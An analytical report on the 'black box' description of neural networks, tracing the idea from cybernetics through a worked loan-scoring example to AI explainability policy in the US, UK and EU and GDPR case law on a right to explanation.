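# The Black Box Description of Neural Networks and the Policy Demand for Explainability

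## What it means to call a neural network a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose inner workings they either cannot see or cannot understand. A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs (an applicant's finances, the pixels of a scan, a passage of text) into outputs through a great many simple calculations. An automatic process adjusts the numbers used in those calculations, so programmers do not choose them one by one. Lawmakers often hear that such networks are black boxes, meaning that nobody can say why a given input led to a given output, even though anybody can see both.

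Much policy starts from the description of neural networks as black boxes. If nobody can say why a network refused someone a loan, it seems natural to give that person a legal right to an explanation, require the lender to state its reasons, or fund public research into how the network works internally. Whether any of these measures can work depends on what people don't know about the network and which people don't know it, and the phrase "black box" doesn't specify either.

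### From a sealed bomb-sight to secret algorithms

Electronic engineers first described the black box, and cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, adopted the concept in the 1950s and 1960s. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) recounts that they used it both as a metaphor and as a physical or mathematical model. W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to it. In his example, an engineer is given a sealed box with input terminals, to which he can apply any voltage, and output terminals, where he can observe the results. He has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby also mentions a real case in which someone had to decide, without opening a faulty secret bomb-sight, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. A doctor testing a patient with brain damage and a child working out a door handle face much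 the same problem.

Ashby wanted a method for studying black boxes and was not complaining about them. The experimenter varies the inputs, keeps a long record of input and output states, and looks for regularities in the record. If the same conditions always lead to the same next state, the experimenter can write down the box's rule of behaviour. Ashby also recognised a limit to the method, which is that everything anyone can learn about a box this way is a rearrangement of the record.

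In a preface added to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, contrasted black boxes with white boxes. A black box performs a definite operation on its input, but we do not necessarily know the structure that performs it. A white box is a network that engineers have built to a plan so that it produces a relation between input and output chosen in advance. Wiener described feeding the same random noise into a black box and a set of white boxes, then adjusting the white boxes until together they behave like the black one. He wrote that the copy would be equivalent in operation but might have a vastly different internal structure, which means that even a perfect imitation of behaviour need not reveal the mechanism.

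A modern neural network fits neither of Wiener's definitions very well. Its developers know its entire structure, including every number in it, so it is not a black box to them, but it is not a white box either because nobody specified the relation between input and output beforehand.

The tone of grievance came later, but an essay in Eurozine traces it to well before the current wave of machine learning. In 1976, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned of decisions resting on programs that no one any longer knew or understood. He meant ordinary programs, written by hand over many years by teams whose members had since left, and ten thousand lines of code were enough to worry him. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the hand-written software that decides eligibility for public benefits,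 where each rule is readable but thousands of interacting rules can still exceed what a person can follow. A policy that assumes incomprehensible software began with neural networks is historically wrong and may exempt some quite old systems.

*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) established the present political use of "black box". Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, liked the term because it can mean either a mysterious system or the recorder in an aeroplane, and he thought that people now face both. Firms record people's lives in detail, and people cannot find out how the firms use the records. He observed that a bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the borrower will never learn exactly how the lender's supplier calculated it. Pasquale defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". The word "remediable" matters because a legislature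 can do something about passwords, confidentiality clauses and deliberate obfuscation. He recognised that complexity also makes systems hard to understand, but judged that in technology companies it mattered less than secrecy. That was a fair view of search rankings and social media feeds in 2015, but it is harder to defend for the neural networks that have come since.

By this point people were using the phrase to make both a claim about knowledge (we do not know how it works) and a political accusation (somebody is using it on us and we cannot hold them to account). Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, separate the two and argue that critics mistakenly move from one to the other. In their view, people look for the politics of an algorithm inside its code, like the visitor to Oxford in Gilbert Ryle's example who has seen the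 colleges and libraries and asks where the university is. Published code may mean nothing to the public, while ride-share drivers learn to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

This seems right as a warning, but it goes too far if it implies that the inside of the network hardly matters. Amazon once built a system to screen job applications and trained it on ten years of résumés. As Rystrøm and colleagues recount, it marked down applications that referred to women's colleges or women's sports. The model did this whether or not any applicant noticed, and a rejected applicant would have had good reason to want somebody to look inside it.

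### Where opacity comes from

Opacity, as a general term, is the condition of not being understandable to a given person. The standard account of its causes is a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises her three roots:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state keeps the workings to itself on purpose.
- **Lack of expertise.** Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, and most people do not have it.
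- **Mismatch of scale.** The machine optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, and human beings neither reason nor attach meanings to things in that way.

Secrecy, lack of expertise and mismatch of scale are worth distinguishing mainly because they call for different remedies. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a clear case of secrecy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes it as a simple statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if the owner's trade-secret claims did not prevent it. A court order would remove that obstacle. Where expertise is missing, a defendant or a regulator can hire an expert. Neither step does much about the mismatch of scale, because even an expert with full access to the model cannot follow how it works.

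Some writers rank the causes of opacity by depth. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) reserves the word "shallow" for opacity that comes from power structures, and separates it from opacity that comes from the method of processing. Shallow opacity can still be important. Most people who meet an automated decision face all of Burrell's causes at once. They may not see the model, could not read it if they did, and would get little help from an expert who could.

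### A network small enough to read

An example makes the mismatch easier to see. Suppose a lender decides on loans with a very small neural network. It takes two inputs, the applicant's income x1 and existing debt x2, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It then computes two intermediate values and a score:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

score = 2·h1 − 3·h2

The expression max(0, …) keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero. The lender approves the loan if the score is 0.5 or above. For an applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.6, h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.4. The score is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, so the lender refuses the loan.

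The fixed numbers in these formulas are the network's *parameters*. Most are *weights*, such as the 2 and the −3 in the last line, which multiply a value before the network adds it to others. This network has nine parameters, including the constants, two of which are zero. The values h1 and h2 are *activations*, which differ from one applicant to the next, while the parameters stay the same.

In practice the parameters would come from *training*, and they would not be such round numbers. Training starts with arbitrary parameters. A program runs past applications through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling much. Nobody decides that the second weight should be −3, so the lender has no record of why it has that value.

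In this network, a higher income can lead to a refusal. This is easy to miss even with every parameter on the page, because income raises h1, which counts in the applicant's favour. An applicant with an income of 0.65 and a debt of 0.35 scores 0.6, and the lender approves. If the income rises to 0.95 and the debt stays the same, the score falls to 0.3 and the lender refuses. The score falls because income also feeds into h2, which counts against the applicant more heavily than h1 counts in favour.

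To find the actual rule one has to work through the cases, according to whether h1 and h2 are zero or not.

| Income and debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income no higher than debt, sum at most 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Income no higher than debt, sum above 1 | 3 − 3·x1 − 3·x2 | Refuse |
| Income above debt, sum at most 1 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | Approve if x1 − x2 is at least 0.25 |
| Income above debt, sum above 1 | 3 − x1 − 5·x2 | Approve if x1 + 5·x2 is at most 2.5 |

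The table can be simplified algebraically to one rule. The lender approves if income exceeds debt by at least 0.25 and income plus five times the debt is at most 2.5. The applicant at (0.8, 0.6) fails both conditions.

All the information in that sentence was already in the nine parameters. Access to the network was complete from the start, but understanding it took further work. The term "black box" blurs the difference between access and understanding, and for large networks the gap between them is nearly the whole problem.

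### The same thing with 175 billion parameters

Two activations, each either zero or nonzero, give only four cases, which is manageable. A single layer of a hundred such units, fed by a hundred inputs, can have 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and reading them at one per second without stopping would take about 5,500 years.

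The developer's engineers can read every parameter of such a model, change any of them, run the model again and record every activation. Where a developer publishes the parameters, as the makers of "open-weight" models do, outsiders can do the same on their own machines. Ashby's engineer had no such access to the bomb-sight. But nobody has an explanation of the model equivalent to that one sentence about income and debt.

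*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because they have too many connections to go through, from systems that are opaque in principle, which no user or developer is in a position to understand. It puts much of machine learning in the second group, arguing that the system has set part of its own program and that no human necessarily oversaw the process or knows which parts came from the data. The loan network is a small counterexample to that reasoning. The table would be just as correct if all nine of the network's parameters had come from training that nobody watched. Not knowing where a number came from makes it hard to explain why it is there, but a person can still work out what it does.

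Wiener was more careful on this point. In a 1960 article that Eurozine quotes, he granted that people may eventually understand any machine they make, but he worried that they might do so long after their criticism could have made a difference. His framing is probably more useful to a regulator because it makes the question about time and effort rather than the limits of the human mind, and research can change the answer.

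Knowing that a system is neural therefore tells us less than people tend to assume about whether it is a black box. Rystrøm and colleagues call a system a "glass box" if it learned its rules from data but experts can still inspect them. The loan network fits that definition even though it is neural. Their own example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect in a Pennsylvania county with a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that gives each variable one weight. They class deep neural networks as black boxes, but they describe the distinction as a spectrum and note that a regression with thousands of variables can also be too much for a person to follow.

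Access to a model's parameters also varies, and it doesn't depend on the model's size. COMPAS is closed even though it is simple, while anybody can download an enormous open-weight language model. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system on other people, whether or not it built the system. A bank that rents a scoring model from a vendor is a deployer, and it may know no more about the model's parameters than its customers do.

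### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

People who want to "open the black box" ask for at least three different things, and policy documents do not always specify which. Rystrøm and colleagues tie *transparency* to democratic participation, so the logic of decisions should be open to public scrutiny. They tie *explainability* to procedural justice, which means that people affected by a decision should receive reasons they can use to contest it. *Interpretability* is the research aim of understanding how a model computes its outputs, and it need not involve the public or the people affected.

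The lender in the example could provide any one of these and withhold the rest. It could publish its nine parameters, which would be transparent but would not help most applicants understand the decision. It could hire a mathematician to work out the table of cases and then keep the table private, which would make the model interpretable but only to the lender. Or it could tell the refused applicant that the debt was too high for the income. The applicant can understand that explanation, but it suggests that a higher income would help, which is false in this case. With an income of 1.0 and the same debt, the score drops from −0.8 to −1.0.

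## How the description entered policy and research funding

Calling a system a "black box" describes what people know about it but does not settle what to do about it. If nobody can say why a network refused a loan, an official could forbid lenders to use the network, require them to test it heavily, insist on a simpler model, or let applicants appeal to a human. From about 2015, many official documents called instead for systems to provide explanations. The meaning of this demand varied, and several documents attached a remedy that has little to do with explanation.

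### DARPA pays for explanations

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, drew up its Explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. In a progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), called machine learning models "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand". On the same slide, Gunning added that the machine's inability to explain its decisions would limit its usefulness. The first statement concerns people's difficulty in understanding the models, which can be addressed in many ways, while the second treats the missing explanation as a defect in the machine that engineers can try to repair.

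The slide also listed questions that a user might want to ask such a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" These questions need different kinds of answers. The first requires an account of a particular decision. Good test results could answer the second without anyone looking inside the model. The answer to the third depends on whether the user can change the model.

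In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the program's aim as building systems that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Researchers had to produce more explainable models, design interfaces that present explanations well, and work out what people need psychologically from an explanation. Eleven teams built the systems, a separate team studied the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The teams worked on two kinds of problem, one in which an analyst sifts through data with the help of a classifier and one in which an operator supervises an autonomous vehicle.

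The programme's managers reviewed the results in 2021, after the teams had run studies with more than 12,000 participants. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. The effect on users' performance was less clear. Explanations could help only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them could itself make people perform worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. The managers also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

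I would not put much weight on the preference result, since people may well like an explanation that misdescribes the model.

DARPA mostly measured users' satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance, so a team could do fairly well without showing that its explanations matched what the model computed.

### London and Brussels

DARPA's typical user was a soldier or analyst deciding whether to rely on a system, while European documents gave more attention to the people affected by a system's decisions. In April 2018 the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The report said that for deep neural networks it was "not yet possible to generate thorough explanations". It made the strictest recommendation of any document discussed here, that nobody should deploy a system that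 could substantially affect a person's life "unless it can generate a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this meant delaying some uses of neural networks.

The committee had considered a different remedy, "technical transparency", which would let experts see how a system works. It thought this would be hard or impossible for some systems, but that regulators should be able to require it where safety was critical, even if it made systems less accurate. It judged explainability more useful for citizens and consumers in most cases. In its June reply, the government was less supportive, warning that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development and that transparency would be prohibitively difficult to achieve in deep learning.

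The definition of "satisfactory" matters a great deal, because a refused applicant may be satisfied with an explanation as misleading as the one about debt and income in the loan example.

A year later, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines acknowledged that an explanation of why a model produced a given output "is not always possible", and called these cases "black boxes". For them, the guidelines asked for other measures, such as "traceability, auditability and transparent communication on system capabilities". The Lords committee had also recognised that some systems cannot explain their decisions, but it concluded that those systems should not be deployed yet. The expert group allowed their deployment with different safeguards, so classifying a system as a black box exempted it from the usual demand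 for an explanation.

The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) listed "opacity ('black box-effect')" among the features of AI that make it hard to check whether anyone has broken the law. An authority that suspects discrimination, for example, cannot prove it if nobody can reconstruct how the decision was made. For high-risk uses, the Commission proposed that developers keep records of their training data and methods, tell deployers what a system can and cannot do, and provide for human oversight, with checks before the system reaches the market. A company could meet nearly all of these requirements without explaining individual decisions to the people affected.

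### The Action Plan makes opacity a research problem

The White House returned to DARPA's concerns in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's passage on interpretability opens with the statement that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy). Technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

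People can predict the behaviour of many things they cannot explain, and Ashby's procedure for studying a sealed box was a way of doing so. The plan's step from explanation to prediction therefore needs a further premise, that testing alone cannot give enough confidence for military use. That may be true, but the plan does not argue for it, and its next heading recommends building up the testing of AI systems.

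As a remedy, the plan proposed that DARPA lead a technology programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The programme would cover interpretability, control (keeping systems within the limits their operators set) and robustness against attack. The plan also recommended giving these subjects priority in the next national research strategy and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things. The passage puts no duty on developers and does not mention people affected by AI decisions, such as applicants refused a loan.

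Interpretability researchers had asked for some of this a few months earlier. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the government that "AI systems are black boxes" and that this made many ambitious applications impossible. They compared interpretability to biochemistry, which let drug companies stop guessing at medicines. They asked for sustained funding, a working group on standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and computing resources set aside for interpretability research.

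Much of their submission is about access to models' internal calculations. Research on "reasoning" models, which write out a long internal monologue before answering, had concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no way to examine the calculations inside its own reasoning models. Their solution was the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research facility that Bau directs. Researchers send code to the secure machines that run a model, and the code inspects or alters the calculations there, so the parameters never leave the owner's control. NSF had awarded $9 million for the facility in 2024.

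This design is sensible, and it deals with secrecy without requiring a company to publish its model. Understanding what the researcher then sees is a separate problem. Bau and colleagues were confident about that too, and wrote that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". They had some early successes, but none that supported so general a claim. They also had an interest in the outcome, since two of the four worked at organisations that build interpretability tools.

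The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a fellow in a policy training scheme, made a similar case with more emphasis on timing. It cited an estimate that reliably understanding how a model works internally could take five to ten years, and forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. If both were right, the government would have to choose between deploying powerful systems it did not understand and falling behind. The memo recommended research funding, agreements under which companies and agencies would attack models to find and study their weaknesses, and a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing.

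The memo acknowledges a difficulty with the purchasing idea. Buyers need a way to rank systems by interpretability, and there is no agreed method. A vendor whose model produces fluent explanations might rank above one whose engineers understand their model better.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, also urged federal agencies to fund interpretability that June. It is hard to say how much any of these documents influenced the plan. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, notes that the White House received more than 10,000 public comments. The plan did take up the request for research, but its instruction on how agencies should buy language models concerns ideological bias and does not mention interpretability.

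### What the government had funded by late 2026

Official lists soon included interpretability. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that a September memo listed it among the key areas for federal AI research. In August 2026, a list of critical technologies included "interpretability and control", according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*.

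Funding followed more slowly. The House Science Committee briefing of January 2026 gives sums for several parts of the plan, including up to $100 million for automated laboratories and $75 million from NSF towards open AI models for science. It restates the interpretability recommendation but gives no figure for it.

The programme requested in the plan is called AI Forge. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met in January 2026 to agree on its research problems. DARPA published the resulting guide for university applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), in June. It defines interpretability broadly, as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans, and divides the subject into five challenges.

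The guide shows how far DARPA's thinking had moved since 2017. It criticizes many current methods for establishing only that some feature "mattered", and calls for testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. It also warns that automated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful to the model, leading operators to trust them too much. One challenge, though, is to trace failures that emerge over many steps "without access to model internals". A team could therefore win interpretability funding under this programme for work that treats the model as a black box throughout.

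In June 2026, DARPA sent universities a request for information that mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project, excluding cloud computing. That cap is a fiftieth of what NSF committed to the open science models. By late August the first round had closed to applicants, and the site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results.

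GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that on 25 November the site listed challenges for a second round but no awards. It still gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule. Interpretability had been reduced to two challenges, predicting failures early and establishing their causes, while a new heading, "AI Assurance", covered the checking of scientific results and continued trust in deployed systems. DARPA may have signed contracts that the site did not list, but sixteen months after the plan, the public could see only a research agenda and an application process.

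This was fairly typical of the plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence in August and counted seven as complete and 54 as partly implemented. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document.

### Explanation in place of access

While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, some European legal scholars argued that the turn to explanation had left the public with less transparency in its original sense of being able to look for itself. A citizen or journalist asks for the minutes of a meeting, gets them, and draws conclusions that the institution may not like. The scholars call this a logic of disclosure. Under what they call a logic of communication, the institution keeps the minutes and explains its reasons instead. The European Central Bank had argued for this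 second approach before anyone applied it to AI, insisting that transparency meant structuring and explaining information as well as releasing it.

On this view, explainable AI gave the second logic a technical form. A company can keep its model secret and generate explanations from a simpler model that approximates it. The company chooses the method, and different methods can pick out different factors for the same decision. Once lawmakers accept such explanations as transparency, they have less reason to override trade secrets. The scholars thought this had shaped the draft Act, which let developers meet many of their duties to deployers with instructions and performance statistics. Inspectors could sometimes obtain source code, but confidentiality rules restricted what they could pass on.

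The scholars accept that access to a large neural network does not help the ordinary citizen understand it, but they point out that journalists, academics and regulators can use raw material on the citizen's behalf. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a learning algorithm used by the tax authorities disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families who challenged the decisions were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. The scholars seem to be right, because a separate explanation for each family, however accurate, could have left the pattern hidden, whereas an outsider with the model and the data could have tested for it.

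Their historical claim that explanation displaced open access is less convincing, because it implies that people had open access to begin with. Freedom of information laws gave people some access to public bodies, with many exceptions, but banks did not publish their scoring formulas even before neural networks. The documents also give the claim mixed support. The Lords committee weighed technical transparency against explainability and mostly chose explainability for citizens, but the White Paper leaned towards records that authorities could inspect.

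A 2016 French law entitled people to an account of how an algorithm had contributed to an administrative decision about them, and confirmed that the public can request source code held by public bodies. The final AI Act also partly addressed the scholars' complaint by requiring public authorities to register their use of many high-risk systems. Explanation can serve as an excuse for secrecy, but lawmakers can require disclosure as well.

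### Duties older than the description

Laws requiring reasons for automated decisions long predate the alarm about neural networks. France's 1978 data protection law gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated processing when the results were used against them. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right to know "the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the EU's current data protection law repeats those words. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

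The drafters of these laws assumed that clerks applied known rules or that programmers had written the reasoning down, so the laws only had to force reluctant institutions to disclose it. Weizenbaum warned in 1976 that this assumption could fail even for ordinary software, but it held well enough for a bank's points table. The claim about neural networks was that an institution might be willing to explain its decisions but have no reasons to disclose.

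The possibility that nobody can know how a system reaches its decisions made the older duties harder to apply, and people drew different conclusions from it. It supports the Lords committee's view that some systems should not yet be in use. It also gives deployers who would rather not explain a decision a more acceptable excuse. And it makes a case for research, which would have made little sense when a bank was simply keeping its points table secret.

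The description therefore probably did little to create legal rights to an explanation, at least in Europe, where the legal wording dates from 1995 and the idea is older. It is much more likely to have produced the research programmes, though the words "black box" may matter less than the belief behind them. The Action Plan's passage on interpretability never uses the phrase, and the spread of neural networks after 2012 would have given DARPA a reason to worry whatever the networks were called.

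### Whether metaphors change policy preferences

Psychologists have tried to measure how metaphors affect people's views on policy. In the best-known experiment, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave participants a short report about crime in a fictional city. Two versions gave the same statistics, but one called crime a beast and the other called it a virus. Readers of the beast version were nearly twenty percentage points more likely to propose policing and punishment, while readers of the virus version leaned more towards social reform. Few mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them.

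Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) repeated the study in four experiments, adding a version with no metaphor and asking for people's preferences before as well as after reading. Participants favored enforcement more after reading the report, regardless of which metaphor it used or whether it used one at all. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinion about crime had changed since their first studies, and they found an effect again with revised answer options. Because the effect depends on the answer options, it is unlikely to be very large.

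Experiments on how AI is described have mostly measured attitudes to a system rather than to policy. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) described the same chatbot with different metaphors, such as a toddler or a trained professional. People who expected less competence rated it more favourably after using it. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied whether a text referred to an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence. They found that the term could affect how complex people thought the system was and, in some situations, how fair they thought it was or how much they trusted it.

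Neither of these AI studies tested the phrase "black box" or measured whether participants wanted a right to an explanation. Even a study that did would be limited evidence of how the phrase affects a parliamentary committee, because survey participants read one paragraph and answer at once, while committee members spend months on a report. The phrase might affect committee members less, because they learn more about the subject, or more, because they hear it from one witness after another.

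## The right to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. For most of that time, lawyers disagreed about whether it gives people a right to explanation, meaning a legal right to learn how an automated decision about them was made. The relevant wording is spread over three places, and the word "explanation" appears only in the one that is not legally binding.

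Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

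Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR is part of the right of access, which lets people ask an organisation what data it holds on them. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give the same information when they obtain the data, without being asked.

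Recital 71, in the preamble to the GDPR, repeats the safeguards in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no rights by itself. The first example of an automated decision in Recital 71 is the refusal of an online credit application.

### The dispute over the wording

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, researchers at Oxford, started the argument in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They wrote that the new law would in effect create such a right, and expected it to cause trouble for machine learning. They thought an adequate explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that a loan applicant could find out, for example, whether belonging to a minority makes approval less likely.

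Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision, and argued that the GDPR requires only the general kind. The safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the European Parliament's draft had put an explanation in the binding text and the negotiators moved it to the preamble. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, before it has made any decision, so the "logic involved" in those articles can only mean the system's general workings. Article 15 uses the same words, and they thought the words should have the same meaning there.

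Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles responded later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They thought the information had to be meaningful to the person who receives it, which in practice means it must enable that person to use their other rights under the GDPR. People can also request access after a decision, so the timing argument about Articles 13 and 14 does not apply to Article 15. Selbst and Powles also doubted that anyone could separate general explanations from specific ones, since a full description of a system, together with the person's data, yields the specific result.

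The loan network from the start of this report supports that last point, but only if the lender describes the system fully. If the lender publishes all nine parameters, a refused applicant can calculate the score of −0.8. Saying only that the system considers income and debt is also a general description, but the applicant can't calculate anything from it. Selbst and Powles's reasoning was correct, but Wachter and her colleagues better understood what a company would choose to disclose if the law let it.

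### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first had to determine who makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the resulting score to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret. It added that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

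In December 2023 the Court rejected that defence (case C-634/21). According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on a later case, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly on" it. The Court's reason was that a bank that buys a score usually does not know how the agency calculated it. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, it alone would owe an explanation, which it usually could not give.

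The judgment also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It did not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". The case itself was clear, because the German court that referred it had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If a lender treats the score as one factor among several and sometimes lends despite a low one, its reliance may not count as strong, and then neither the lender nor the agency would have made a solely automated decision.

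### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered what an explanation must contain. The case concerned an explanation sought by a woman identified only as CK. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness too low.

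CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrets. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this information was not enough for her to understand the score. The ruling became final and the agency disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court.

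The second court appointed an expert to say what the agency ought to disclose. The expert's list was demanding:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to hand over the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, to check that the formula was the real one. There was good reason for suspicion, because the score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had turned her down as a bad risk.

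### What the explanation has to contain

In February 2025, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. The ruling refutes the argument that the GDPR promises only a general description. The Court relied on Recital 71, although not as a source of rights. It reasoned that the purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument in 2017.

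The Court reasoned partly by comparing translations. In the English and German versions, "meaningful" can suggest either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Dutch word means "useful" and the Romanian word means "relevant". The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information should satisfy all of them. The Czech and Polish versions express "logic" with words for procedure and principles. The Court drew on these for its central requirement that the organisation explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

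A complex formula alone does not meet that standard because an ordinary person cannot follow it, and neither does a detailed account of every step. The expert's list would therefore not have been enough for CK, even though it was far more than she had received. The Court did not forbid companies from also sending the formula, which someone who wants to hire a statistician might prefer, but the judgment gives the individual no general right to it.

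The Court also said that the complexity of the processing does not release an organisation from the duty to explain, which may be the most important point in the judgment for neural networks. A lender cannot lawfully refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its model is a black box. The Court did not say what a lender should do if its model really is one. The lender could replace the model with a simpler one, or it could produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates afterwards. A post-hoc explanation may not match what the model computed, and in that case it would not describe the principles "actually applied".

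The Court suggested that an acceptable explanation could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation and have several methods for computing one. It suits the Court's standard fairly well because it is short, needs no mathematics and can leave out the formula. However, the Court said only that the national court "could" find such information sufficient, so providing it does not guarantee that a lender has complied.

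The judgment gives CK less protection against her other worry, that the explanation might be false. The Court said that the agency must explain why the result it had reported to her differed from the one that led to the refusal. But it did not adopt the expert's proposal that she should receive enough material to check the explanation herself. Her right to verify covers her personal data, such as her address. CK noticed the discrepancy only because the two results plainly contradicted each other. If the agency had given her a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she would have had no discrepancy to notice, and only an authority with access to the system could have found the error.

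### Trade secrets and a different black box

Austrian law generally gave people no right of access where an answer would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. An organisation that believes an explanation would expose its trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

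In its questions, the Viennese court used the term "black box" for the confidential channel through which a judge sees the protected material and the applicant does not. The court proposed this channel as a way to look into another black box, the company's formula. A judge who can examine the formula can check the company's account without revealing the formula to competitors.

The procedure takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, which had been deciding in its own favour. However, it is slow. The Luxembourg judgment came more than five years after the federal court ruled for CK, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people will litigate for that long over ten euros a month. In practice, the ruling will probably be most useful to data protection authorities, which can now demand explanations from credit agencies without first arguing about whether the right exists.

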